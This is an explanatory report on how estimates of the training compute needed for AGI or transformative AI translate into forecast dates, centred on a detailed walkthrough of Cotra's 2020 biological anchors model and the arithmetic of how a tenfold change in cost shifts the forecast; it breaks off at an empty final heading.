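# How estimates of the compute needed for AGI set forecasts of its arrival

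## Training compute, model size and AI forecasts

Compute-based forecasting estimates when developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The forecaster guesses how much computation it would take to train such a system, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, and finds the first year in which they could afford enough. In the best-known forecast of this kind, from 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to help estimate how much computation training would require. Lowering that estimate tends to make the forecast date earlier, though it is harder to say by how much.

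### What it takes to train a model

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Model size is the number of parameters. Developers train the model on text split into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Loss measures the remaining error, so lower is better.

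In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that doubling the parameter count, with plenty of data, cut the loss by about 5%. Formulas that predict loss from parameters, data or compute are called scaling laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that they are fits to a particular range of experiments and that the slope can differ outside it. Lowering loss even modestly takes a large multiple of compute, which is one reason forecasters count compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A given drop in loss also doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability, so a forecaster who wants to know when AI can do a scientist's job needs a further argument to connect the two. Developers still track loss. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that late in 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity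 of its base models over time (perplexity is loss on another scale) and suggested it as a gauge of progress.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), that go into training a model. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a short rule gives a good estimate. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues therefore put the total at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

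training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes GPT-3, an OpenAI model with about 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took an estimated 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need ten years to do that many. The estimate leaves out the attention operation, which relates the tokens of a passage to one another and typically used less than a tenth of the compute in models of that generation.

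Model size and training compute are different things, though people often confuse them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) includes a table with two DeepMind models that show the difference. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, which took 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters, 70 billion, but was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, which took slightly more compute, 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP.

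The rule needs adjusting for newer models. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule with 13 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would overstate the figure about thirtyfold. Many developers also add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes attempts at problems and the training program rewards the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) keeps the factor of 6 for the initial training on text and counts this later stage separately, at 8 FLOP per parameter for each token the model writes, or 10 if a second, reference model also processes the attempts.

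Companies often publish neither a model's parameter count nor the number of tokens it was trained on. In those cases, the research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI models, estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their running time and peak speed, then adjusts for large training runs typically achieving 30–50% of that peak. The margins of error in Epoch AI's *Estimation* range from a factor of 3 either way for a well-documented model to a factor of 31 for a speculative case such as GPT-4. Forecasts that extrapolate from past training runs therefore start from somewhat uncertain data.

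### Where requirement and supply meet

The compute requirement is a forecaster's estimate of the training compute needed to reach a stated capability with the methods of a stated year. Supply is the compute a developer can afford for a single training run. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 lay summary of Cotra's work, sets the forecast date at the point when AI labs can afford the required training. On its assumptions, that training would have cost something like a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast date therefore depends on how fast the cost of training falls and the amount labs can spend rises.

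The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Those two rates multiply to about 5.2, close to the observed growth, though the periods differ, so the fit is partly luck. Most of the growth therefore comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although this spending covers much more than any one training run. The largest known run in Epoch AI's overview of its data, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

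The requirement falls because researchers find better methods and data, so the same capability takes less compute each year. Forecasters call this algorithmic progress. In an older estimate for language models, from Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, it was equivalent to a doubling of compute every 5 to 14 months. The requirement would fall by a factor of about 5 a year at the fast end of that range and less than 2 at the slow end.

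If both trends hold steady, the crossing date is a one-line calculation. Write the gap between requirement and supply in orders of magnitude, and divide by the orders of magnitude that close each year:

years until the crossing = gap ÷ (yearly growth of supply + yearly fall of requirement)

In a hypothetical case, AGI requires five orders of magnitude more training compute than is currently available. If the supply grows fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure, it rises by about 0.7 orders of magnitude annually. If the requirement also falls by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the gap shrinks by one order of magnitude a year and closes after five years.

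Actual forecasts use probability distributions instead of the single numbers in this example. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, published by Epoch AI in 2023, presents a model with four inputs: the compute requirement, the growth of spending up to a ceiling set by the size of the world economy, the improvement in chips per dollar, and algorithmic progress. The author centred the requirement on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 methods, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude, so the range within one standard deviation of the centre spans a factor of about a million. After an allowance for delays and for errors in the model, the forecast had a median of 2045 and a most likely year of 2029.

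Some forecasters instead hold the compute requirement at its level in a reference year and multiply the supply of compute by the efficiency gained since then. The result is called effective compute. This method gives the same date as lowering the requirement, provided the efficiency gain is counted only once. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses this method, but its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) points out that effective compute can't be calculated without choosing a measure of capability, because efficiency means reaching the same capability with less compute. The update also calls the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

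### Three ways for the obstacle to shrink

People who say that the compute problem "got easier" may mean any of three things, and each changes a different part of the calculation.

They may mean that the requirement was lower all along. Cotra's model assumes that the AI must be about ten times the size of a human brain, but Karnofsky acknowledges that a smaller one might be enough. In that case, only the estimate would have changed. In the invented example, cutting the estimated requirement tenfold reduces the gap from five orders of magnitude to four and the wait from five years to four.

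They may mean that the requirement is falling faster than forecasters assumed. If it falls by 0.55 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.3, the example again gives four years, though the match is a coincidence. If the gap were ten orders of magnitude, the one-off tenfold cut would shorten the forecast by one year, from ten to nine, while the faster fall would shorten it by two. A revised rate matters more the further away the goal is. A forecaster needs measurements over several years to justify it, since one good result may be progress on the ordinary trend that came early.

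Or they may mean that developers can afford more compute than expected, because chips got cheaper or investors provided more money. In that case, AGI is no easier to train than before. The evidence for this comes from company accounts and chip prices and has little to do with how AI systems learn.

The compute required for AGI and the supply of compute can affect each other. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* treats a gain in efficiency as a cut in the price of AI. Whether total spending then rises or falls depends on how easily AI can replace other goods and services. If it replaces them easily, spending rises, so a lower compute requirement also increases the supply of compute. If AI is mainly useful in combination with other things, total spending could fall, which would offset some of the speedup in AGI's arrival.

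### AGI, transformative AI and the choice of milestone

Estimates of the compute needed for AGI depend on how AGI is defined, and definitions vary a good deal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 definition, written with international security in mind, that describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and are usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The more common definition, a system that can do whatever a human can, doesn't specify which human. Epoch AI noted in 2023 that it could be the median person, someone in the top tenth, or everyone.

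Partly for this reason, several forecasters estimate when transformative AI, rather than AGI, will arrive. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify by doing all the work of human scientists on a technology that drives such a change, or by doing the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 at about the cost of a human worker. Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than AGI, so an AI that was superb at generating and testing scientific hypotheses but poor at much else might qualify.

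A narrower skill should take less training than mastery of everything, so the compute requirement and the forecast date both depend on the choice of milestone. The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones separately. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The other is AGI, which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The update models AGI as arriving some time after the Automated Coder.

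Milestones defined by economic effect also add a delay between training a system and deploying it widely. Epoch AI's 2023 framework counts transformative AI as having arrived when world output or energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30%, or when fewer than a billion people remain alive. Training a capable enough system would not meet any of these conditions unless it was also run at scale. The author estimated that all the world's AI chips in 2023 could have supported at most about 10 million human-equivalent workers, even with software as efficient as the brain. Two forecasters who agree on when developers will train such a system could still publish dates years apart.

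### The inference and its conditions

The simplest version of the argument is that if compute is the obstacle to AGI, then AGI will arrive sooner if less additional compute is needed. The arithmetic is correct, because a smaller gap closing at the same speed closes earlier. Applying the argument to a real forecast requires three further conditions.

Holding the speed of progress fixed when the estimate of the compute needed for AGI falls is an assumption. It may not hold, because the discovery that lowers the estimate may also change how much developers spend, or may come from evidence about how fast methods will improve.

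How far a new method should move a forecast also depends on what the forecaster already expected. Someone who assumed that the compute requirement halves every year has no reason to change the date when a new method halves it on schedule. A larger reduction should bring the date forward, and a year with no reduction should push it back.

Finally, Karnofsky notes that Cotra's forecast could be too early because it assumes that computing power is the bottleneck. Developers must also hire researchers and run experiments, and above all they need a way for the AI to practise important tasks a huge number of times. This is easy to arrange for predicting the next word of a text, but it may be prohibitively hard for running a scientific project over several months. If so, cheaper compute would make AGI arrive sooner only to the extent that it helped developers work out how to provide that practice.

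## How a brain-sized model was turned into a date

Cotra's 2020 forecast gives a number for every term in this calculation, so a reader can follow it from a fact about synapses to a mid-century date. Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Cotra told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that the organisation wanted to know whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years, because the answer affected what it should fund.

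*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when a developer could afford to train a single transformative AI (TAI) model. A model is transformative if many copies of it, working across the economy, would make growth about ten times faster, so that output doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra estimated the compute needed with 2020's methods, allowing researchers two to five years to work on the problem.

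Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra had no measurement to start from. Cotra could have extrapolated from AI's progress over the decades, but people disagreed widely about how to measure it. Some told Cotra that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and the goal was a thousand years away. Others thought vision, hearing and language were already solved and only needed to be combined. Cotra turned to biology because a forecaster can at least express the brain's computation in FLOP, however uncertain the figure.

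### From the brain to a model

The starting number came from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, considered four methods of estimation, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's abilities. Astral Codex Ten (2022), a blog that reviewed Cotra's report, gives his range as 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, a factor of 10,000.

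The simplest argument for 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second is based on synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ of them, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten floating-point operations. Neurons may also compute internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the processes inside a neuron would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as a synaptic firing to dominate the total. Critics of the estimate suspect that the brain does more computation somewhere else. Cotra told Filan that Carlsmith had gone through many of the places it could be and found most of them implausible. She was happy to adopt his result but expected others to disagree. Cotra considered this the most important number in the model, and every anchor depends on it, though the evolutionary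 one only partly.

Forecasters in the 1990s, including Ray Kurzweil, more or less stopped at this point. They expected AGI once a computer as powerful as the brain cost only $1,000 or $10,000, so their forecasts tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had underestimated the largest cost, which was finding the software for such a computer to run. In machine learning, that means training a model.

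Before estimating the compute needed for training, Cotra had to decide how a transformative model would compare with a brain. She divided the brain's estimated compute by ten because the model needn't do everything a brain does, then multiplied by about a hundred because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. Eyes have better resolution than cameras and take fewer resources to make, and although solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do, they take far more resources to manufacture. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the report, compared a number of such pairs and found that the human-made version was typically one to three orders of magnitude worse on energy use. The result was a model ten times the size of the brain, running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

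Cotra also checked the adjustment against existing AI. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and it seemed to Cotra about as impressive as a honeybee. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer had no idea what that comparison meant, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle it. The tenfold figure is a judgement, though Cotra put a wide distribution around it.

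Cotra next converted computation into parameters. In ordinary neural networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations per input. Cotra estimated that a model would need to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second to work at human speed. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about four, and a fighter pilot reacts in about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ operations a second could have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra expected researchers to favour fewer parameters, which need less training data, and divided 10¹⁶ by about 30. That gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.

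### The cost of training it

Cotra estimated training compute with this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per subjective second. A subjective second is one second of experience at human pace, though the hardware may run the model much faster. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model must learn from, where K and α are constants fitted to past training results, mainly those of Kaplan and colleagues. Cotra put α at about 0.8, so doubling the parameters raises the number of data points by about 74%. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time that one data point takes.

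Cotra's report also works through a smaller case, estimating the cost of training a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She guessed that the model would need a brain between a bee's and a mouse's in size, with at least 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Learning a game takes a person some hours, so she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds and by 10¹¹ FLOP per second gives roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Cotra was not surprised that nobody had spent that much to teach an AI to learn games.

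The size of the model affects training compute in two ways. A model that does ten times as much computation per second usually also has ten times as many parameters, so it needs more data. Training compute rises by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63. Making the model ten times the size of the brain therefore adds nearly two orders of magnitude to the training requirement, and any error in Carlsmith's estimate is magnified in the same way.

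### How long before the model knows whether it succeeded

Horizon length has a larger effect still. For a language model, one predicted word is one data point. A model that plays a ten-minute game and learns only at the end whether it won needs ten minutes for each one. If it spends an hour on a maths problem before looking up the answer, the data point takes an hour. For an animal under natural selection, it takes years to find out whether it has reproduced. (METR's time horizon, which comes up later in this report, is something else: it describes the length of task that a finished model can do.)

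Cotra called horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty in the neural-network estimates and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She split that range into three bands:

| Band | Horizon length | Middle of the band | Median training requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
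| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | about 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP |

The medians come from a simulation that draws each input from a range. Multiplying the central values by hand gives higher figures, such as about 2 × 10³² FLOP for a 32-second horizon. With either method, lengthening the horizon from seconds to a year raises the requirement by six or seven orders of magnitude, even though the model's size doesn't change.

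The case for long horizons starts from how much experience neural networks need to learn. GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, and DeepMind's StarCraft program played the equivalent of 400,000 years of the game, while a professional player trains for a few. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. She doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand, and thought they would have to train a model until it developed its own, which is called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have produced the human ability to learn by selecting over generations that lasted months or years. If it takes that long to tell a slightly better learner from a slightly worse one, each data point takes a lot of compute.

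There are several ways to avoid this problem. A person can reward early steps that tend to lead to good results, as parents do with homework, so that training doesn't have to wait for the outcome. A long piece of reasoning may consist of short steps that a model can learn separately. Some long-term behaviour may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played at a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts around 20, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

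Most real training would mix horizons, and the average would depend heavily on the mixture. Suppose developers devote a fixed share of the training data to skills that play out in one second, the same share of what remains to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. Cotra calculates that the effective horizon is 4.4 years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%. She noticed that people's intuitions about this seemed to explain much of their disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive. In 2021 she said that nobody had studied effective horizon length directly, and that studying it was the most useful thing scaling-law researchers could do for forecasters.

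### The other three anchors

The three horizon bands are three of the report's six biological anchors. The other three use biology differently, and Cotra spent less time on them.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used for its StarCraft program. Cotra raised the median to 10²⁷ because existing models needed far more experience than people do, and because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects. She called the choice of a thousandfold increase somewhat arbitrary.

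The evolution anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors, and of everything living alongside them, since neurons first appeared around 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed an average population of 10²¹ creatures, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Researchers could surely waste less computation than evolution did, for instance by using smaller populations, and Cotra thought there was a case for a lower figure. She kept 10⁴¹, which she called "an easy fudge", partly to make up for things the estimate omits, such as evolution before neurons.

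The genome anchor lies between them. Evolution searched through genomes that build brains, and the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. This anchor still assumes brain-sized computation and a horizon of years, but only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte, which brings the median requirement to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Nobody designs neural networks with so few parameters for so much computation. Cotra also objected that if the genome determined how much compute learning to learn takes, the model that picks up video games would have cost little more than $2 million to train, and somebody should have built one. She found the anchor more believable as a guess about how much of an ordinary model's training has to involve long horizons.

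### The weights and the cut at the bottom

Cotra then asked how likely each anchor was to be about right:

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁷ FLOP (10²⁸ after the cut described below) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
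| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these is enough | higher than any anchor | 10% |

Each anchor is a wide distribution around its median, and the whole set spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The long-horizon anchor was Cotra's "naive default", a cautious view that assumes no shortcuts. She thought there was an 80% chance that it, or an approach needing less compute, would work. She gave the most weight to the medium-horizon anchor because she expected at least some shortcuts to succeed.

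Cotra's 10% probability for "none of these" looks low for a method nobody had tried at anything near the necessary scale. She argued that AI had already been far more efficient than evolution. The entire StarCraft training run used less computation than evolution used in one second, so if AI needed as much as evolution did, the result should have been only about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish. She could imagine someone defending a probability of 25%, but not 50%.

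In the interview Cotra called the weighting "definitely the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and it drew nearly all the criticism. She tested it by giving every anchor the same weight. This hardly changed the median or the probability of transformative AI within 30 years, but it greatly changed the probabilities for the first five and ten years. That sensitivity is troubling because Open Philanthropy cared most about whether AI might come early.

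The probabilities for the early years also depend on an adjustment Cotra made at the low end of the compute range. Some of the anchors, especially the lifetime anchor, implied a fair chance that developers in 2020 could already afford to train a transformative model. Cotra doubted this. The StarCraft run had cost about $1 million for 10²³ FLOP, and if that much compute were enough, some company would probably have already built a transformative model, or at least a very profitable precursor. So she reduced the probability below 10²³ FLOP to almost zero. The reduction shrank gradually between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and she made none above that. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The other anchors lost less than 5%.

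People who expected AI within five years complained that Cotra was ruling out their view in advance. "Which I sort of am," she conceded to Filan, "but not in an absolute sense." The argument is convincing at $1 million but weakens as the price rises, because a company will risk billions only if it already has some reason to think the attempt would work. Cotra's sliding scale allows for that. She guessed that without this argument, and the related expectation that AI would become lucrative gradually, the forecast would have been at least five years earlier.

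### What developers could afford

In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, an estimate Cotra considered optimistic. At that price, the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost 300,000 trillion dollars. Her forecast relies on three trends to make that much compute affordable.

Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Astral Codex Ten notes that the price had recently been halving only every three to four years, and that Cotra expected new chips to bring back the older trend. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the hardware side of the model, lists where the gains might come from over about 20 years: a factor of 3 from better transistors, 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and three factors of 2 from cheaper production once designs settle down, for a combined factor of 144. To set a long-run limit, Cotra "just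 assumed, or guessed" that the next 80 years would bring six orders of magnitude of improvement, half the 12 of the past 75 years.

Cotra also assumed, extrapolating from recent growth, that spending on the largest training runs would rise from $1 million to $1 billion by 2025, and then double every two to two and a half years. Cotra capped it at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, which itself grows at 3% a year. On these assumptions, spending reaches the cap in about 2050. Cotra compared this level of spending with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each took around 0.5% of American GDP for about four years, and thought AI would be worth more than either. Some readers found a training run costing close to a trillion dollars absurd, while others said it was far less than a rational company would pay for transformative AI.

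The third trend is algorithmic progress, for which the evidence was thin. Cotra relied mostly on an OpenAI study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less compute than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, or a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She reasoned that many researchers can work directly on image recognition, a narrow task with a clear score, but nobody can directly reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model before one exists. She also capped the total improvement at a factor ranging from 100 for the anchors that needed the least compute to 100,000 for the evolution anchor. In the interview, she said she had "basically nothing to go on" when she made up these limits.

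Cotra writes in the report, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time thinking about this one. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reprints the passage and identifies this input as the main reason for a forecast that now looks too late.

### The year where the lines cross

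If each trend continues at its full rate until it hits its limit, the medium-horizon anchor gives a date of 2045. By then the price of compute has halved ten times and a dollar buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, so a developer willing to spend $300 billion on one training run can afford 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. The requirement, which started at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and halved every two years, has reached its floor of a thousandth of that, which is also 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Cotra's own curves level off gradually as they approach their limits, which makes the date later.

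The full model does this for the whole weighted distribution, adding up for each year the probability that the required compute is attainable by then. Astral Codex Ten reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra quoted the median as 2053 in the interview and rounded it to 2050. She also published two alternative sets of inputs, an aggressive one with a median of 2040 and a conservative one with a median of 2090.

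The anchors' dates differ less than their compute estimates would suggest. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, every anchor except evolution reaches a 50% chance by about 2060. The evolution anchor reaches 50% only in about 2090 and then stays near it. The curves flatten late in the century because Cotra limited how far algorithms and chips could improve, and after that only economic growth adds to the compute developers can afford. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer was nervous that such different and partly invented numbers mostly gave dates within 20 years of 2050, which was also where surveys and forecasting sites tended to put human-level AI. Exponential growth explains some of this clustering, since it turns very large differences in compute into differences of a few decades.

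The spread around 2050 leaves out much of Cotra's uncertainty. The simulation treats the compute requirement as a distribution, but the price of compute, spending and algorithmic progress each follow a single path. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this made the model overconfident. The objection seems right, especially for algorithmic progress, where Cotra had the least evidence. She let users of her spreadsheet change any of the values. She also warned in the post that released the report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the estimates were "very much in flux", and asked readers not to share the graphs in isolation.

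Cotra's forecast depends on the assumption that some amount of compute within the biological range would let researchers train a transformative model within a few years, using methods they already had. She thought this was about 90% likely. Someone who gives it 10%, because they think transformative AI requires an idea nobody has had yet, will get at most a 10% chance of it arriving this century, whatever other numbers they enter in the spreadsheet, including the price of computing.

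## How many years a tenfold change in cost is worth

If training a transformative model takes a tenth of the compute a forecaster assumed, the forecast date moves earlier by the time effective compute takes to grow tenfold. That is two and a half to three years on the inputs Cotra used for the years after 2025, or about one year at the pace of the past few years.

### The conversion

Say the requirement is G orders of magnitude above what developers can afford, and effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year. The two meet after G/g years. Cut the requirement by x orders of magnitude and they meet after (G − x)/g years instead. The difference is

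years gained = x ÷ g

As long as growth is steady, a tenfold cut in cost brings AGI forward by the same number of years whether it was ten years away or fifty.

In Cotra's published template spreadsheet, the starting values for 2025 onwards have the price of compute halving every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training run doubling every two years, and algorithmic progress halving the compute requirement every two years. The falling price adds 0.4 doublings of effective compute a year, and spending and algorithms add 0.5 each, for a total of 1.4. A doubling is 0.30 orders of magnitude, so g is 0.42 orders of magnitude a year. A tenfold change in the requirement is therefore worth 2.4 years, and a twofold change is worth about eight and a half months.

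Those rates can't last in Cotra's forecast, which caps spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. If spending on a training run is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, it reaches the cap in about 2042. After that it grows only with GDP, at 3% a year, so g falls to 0.28 and the value of a tenfold saving rises to 3.5 years.

The template uses placeholder values and weights every anchor equally. Cotra's published best guess assumes slightly slower change, according to the inputs listed in Hadshar (2023), *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Spending doubles every 2.5 years, and the requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. With these inputs, a factor of ten is worth between 2.6 and 3.1 years.

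According to Astral Codex Ten, effective compute has actually been growing 10.7-fold a year, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed. That is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold reduction in the compute needed for AGI brings its forecast arrival forward by slightly less than one year.

| Inputs | Growth (orders of magnitude a year) | Value of a tenfold saving |
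|---|---|---|
| Cotra's template, before the spending cap | 0.42 | 2.4 years |
| Cotra's template, after the spending cap | 0.28 | 3.5 years |
| Cotra's best guess, before the spending cap | 0.33–0.39 | 2.6–3.1 years |
| Cotra's best guess, after the spending cap | 0.22–0.28 | 3.5–4.6 years |
| Recent growth (Astral Codex Ten) | 1.03 | 1.0 year |

A tenfold change in cost is worth many more years when progress slows. Cotra also limited how far algorithms could improve. Once algorithms and spending have both reached their limits, only cheaper chips and economic growth are left to drive progress, and a tenfold change is worth seven and a half years. If chips stopped improving too, it would be worth nearly 80 years.

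### Errors in the growth rate

An error in the compute requirement shifts the forecast date once, whereas an error in the growth rate compounds every year. The template's inputs imply that effective compute grows about 2.6-fold a year. If it actually grows 10.7-fold, the forecast of effective compute is too low by a factor of four after one year and by a factor of more than a thousand after five.

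At the price in Cotra's template, 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The medium-horizon anchor's median requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 7.9 orders of magnitude higher. At the template's growth rates, the gap closes in 2044, or in 2041 if the requirement is ten times lower. The date moves by three years instead of 2.4 because part of the change falls after spending has reached its cap. If the requirement is right but effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the gap closes in 2032. At the template's growth rates, the requirement would have to be about 45,000 times lower to give that date.

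The short- and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is about 17 years at the growth rate in Cotra's template but less than seven at the recent rate. Astral Codex Ten therefore goes a little far in concluding that the choice of horizon length hardly mattered compared with algorithmic progress. Faster growth makes disagreements about the compute requirement matter less. Two forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand are seven years apart in Cotra's template, but only three if recent growth continues.

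### From a date to a probability

Nobody knows how much compute AGI requires, so a forecaster spreads probability over many possible values. The probability that developers can afford to train AGI by 2040 is the share of the distribution below the effective compute they will have in 2040. Cutting the requirement tenfold shifts the whole distribution down by one order of magnitude, so the probability for 2040 rises to what it would otherwise have been x/g years later.

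Hadshar reports that Cotra's best guess gives an 8% chance that the compute is affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Between 2030 and 2050 the probability rises by an average of 1.9 percentage points a year. In that period, a tenfold saving moves the forecast about three years earlier, so it adds five or six points to the probability for a year such as 2040. After 2050 the probability rises much more slowly, so the saving adds only two or three points, even though it moves the forecast by more years. Cotra gave a 10% chance that no amount of compute in the biological range is enough, and in that case the saving adds nothing.

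Forecasters also have to update the distribution as developers spend more without reaching AGI. Cotra did this once, for 2020, by removing nearly all the probability below 10²³ FLOP and rescaling the rest, but the same reasoning applies every year. Suppose a forecaster gave 50% to requirements that developers will be able to afford by 2040, including 10% to requirements they have since exceeded. Removing that 10% leaves 40 out of 90, so the chance of AGI by 2040 falls to 44%.

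So far this correction has removed little of the probability in Cotra's distribution. Grok 4's training run, the largest Epoch AI knows of, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, that is equivalent to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. This exceeds the median of the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave a weight of only 5%, but is a hundredth of the median of the short-horizon anchor. The correction should also be gradual, because Cotra's requirement allows researchers a few years to work out how to use the compute, and because one large run that falls short doesn't prove that a better-designed run of the same size would also fall short.

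With the correction, x/g overestimates how far the forecast moves for anyone who thinks AGI is close. Suppose someone spreads their probability evenly over the next ten orders of magnitude of compute, so their median is five orders of magnitude away. New evidence then lowers all their estimates of the compute needed by a factor of ten. A tenth of their probability now falls on amounts of compute that have already failed to produce AGI, so they have to discard it. The rest covers nine orders of magnitude, with a median 4.5 away. Their median date moves half as far as x/g predicts.

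#### Twelve more orders of magnitude

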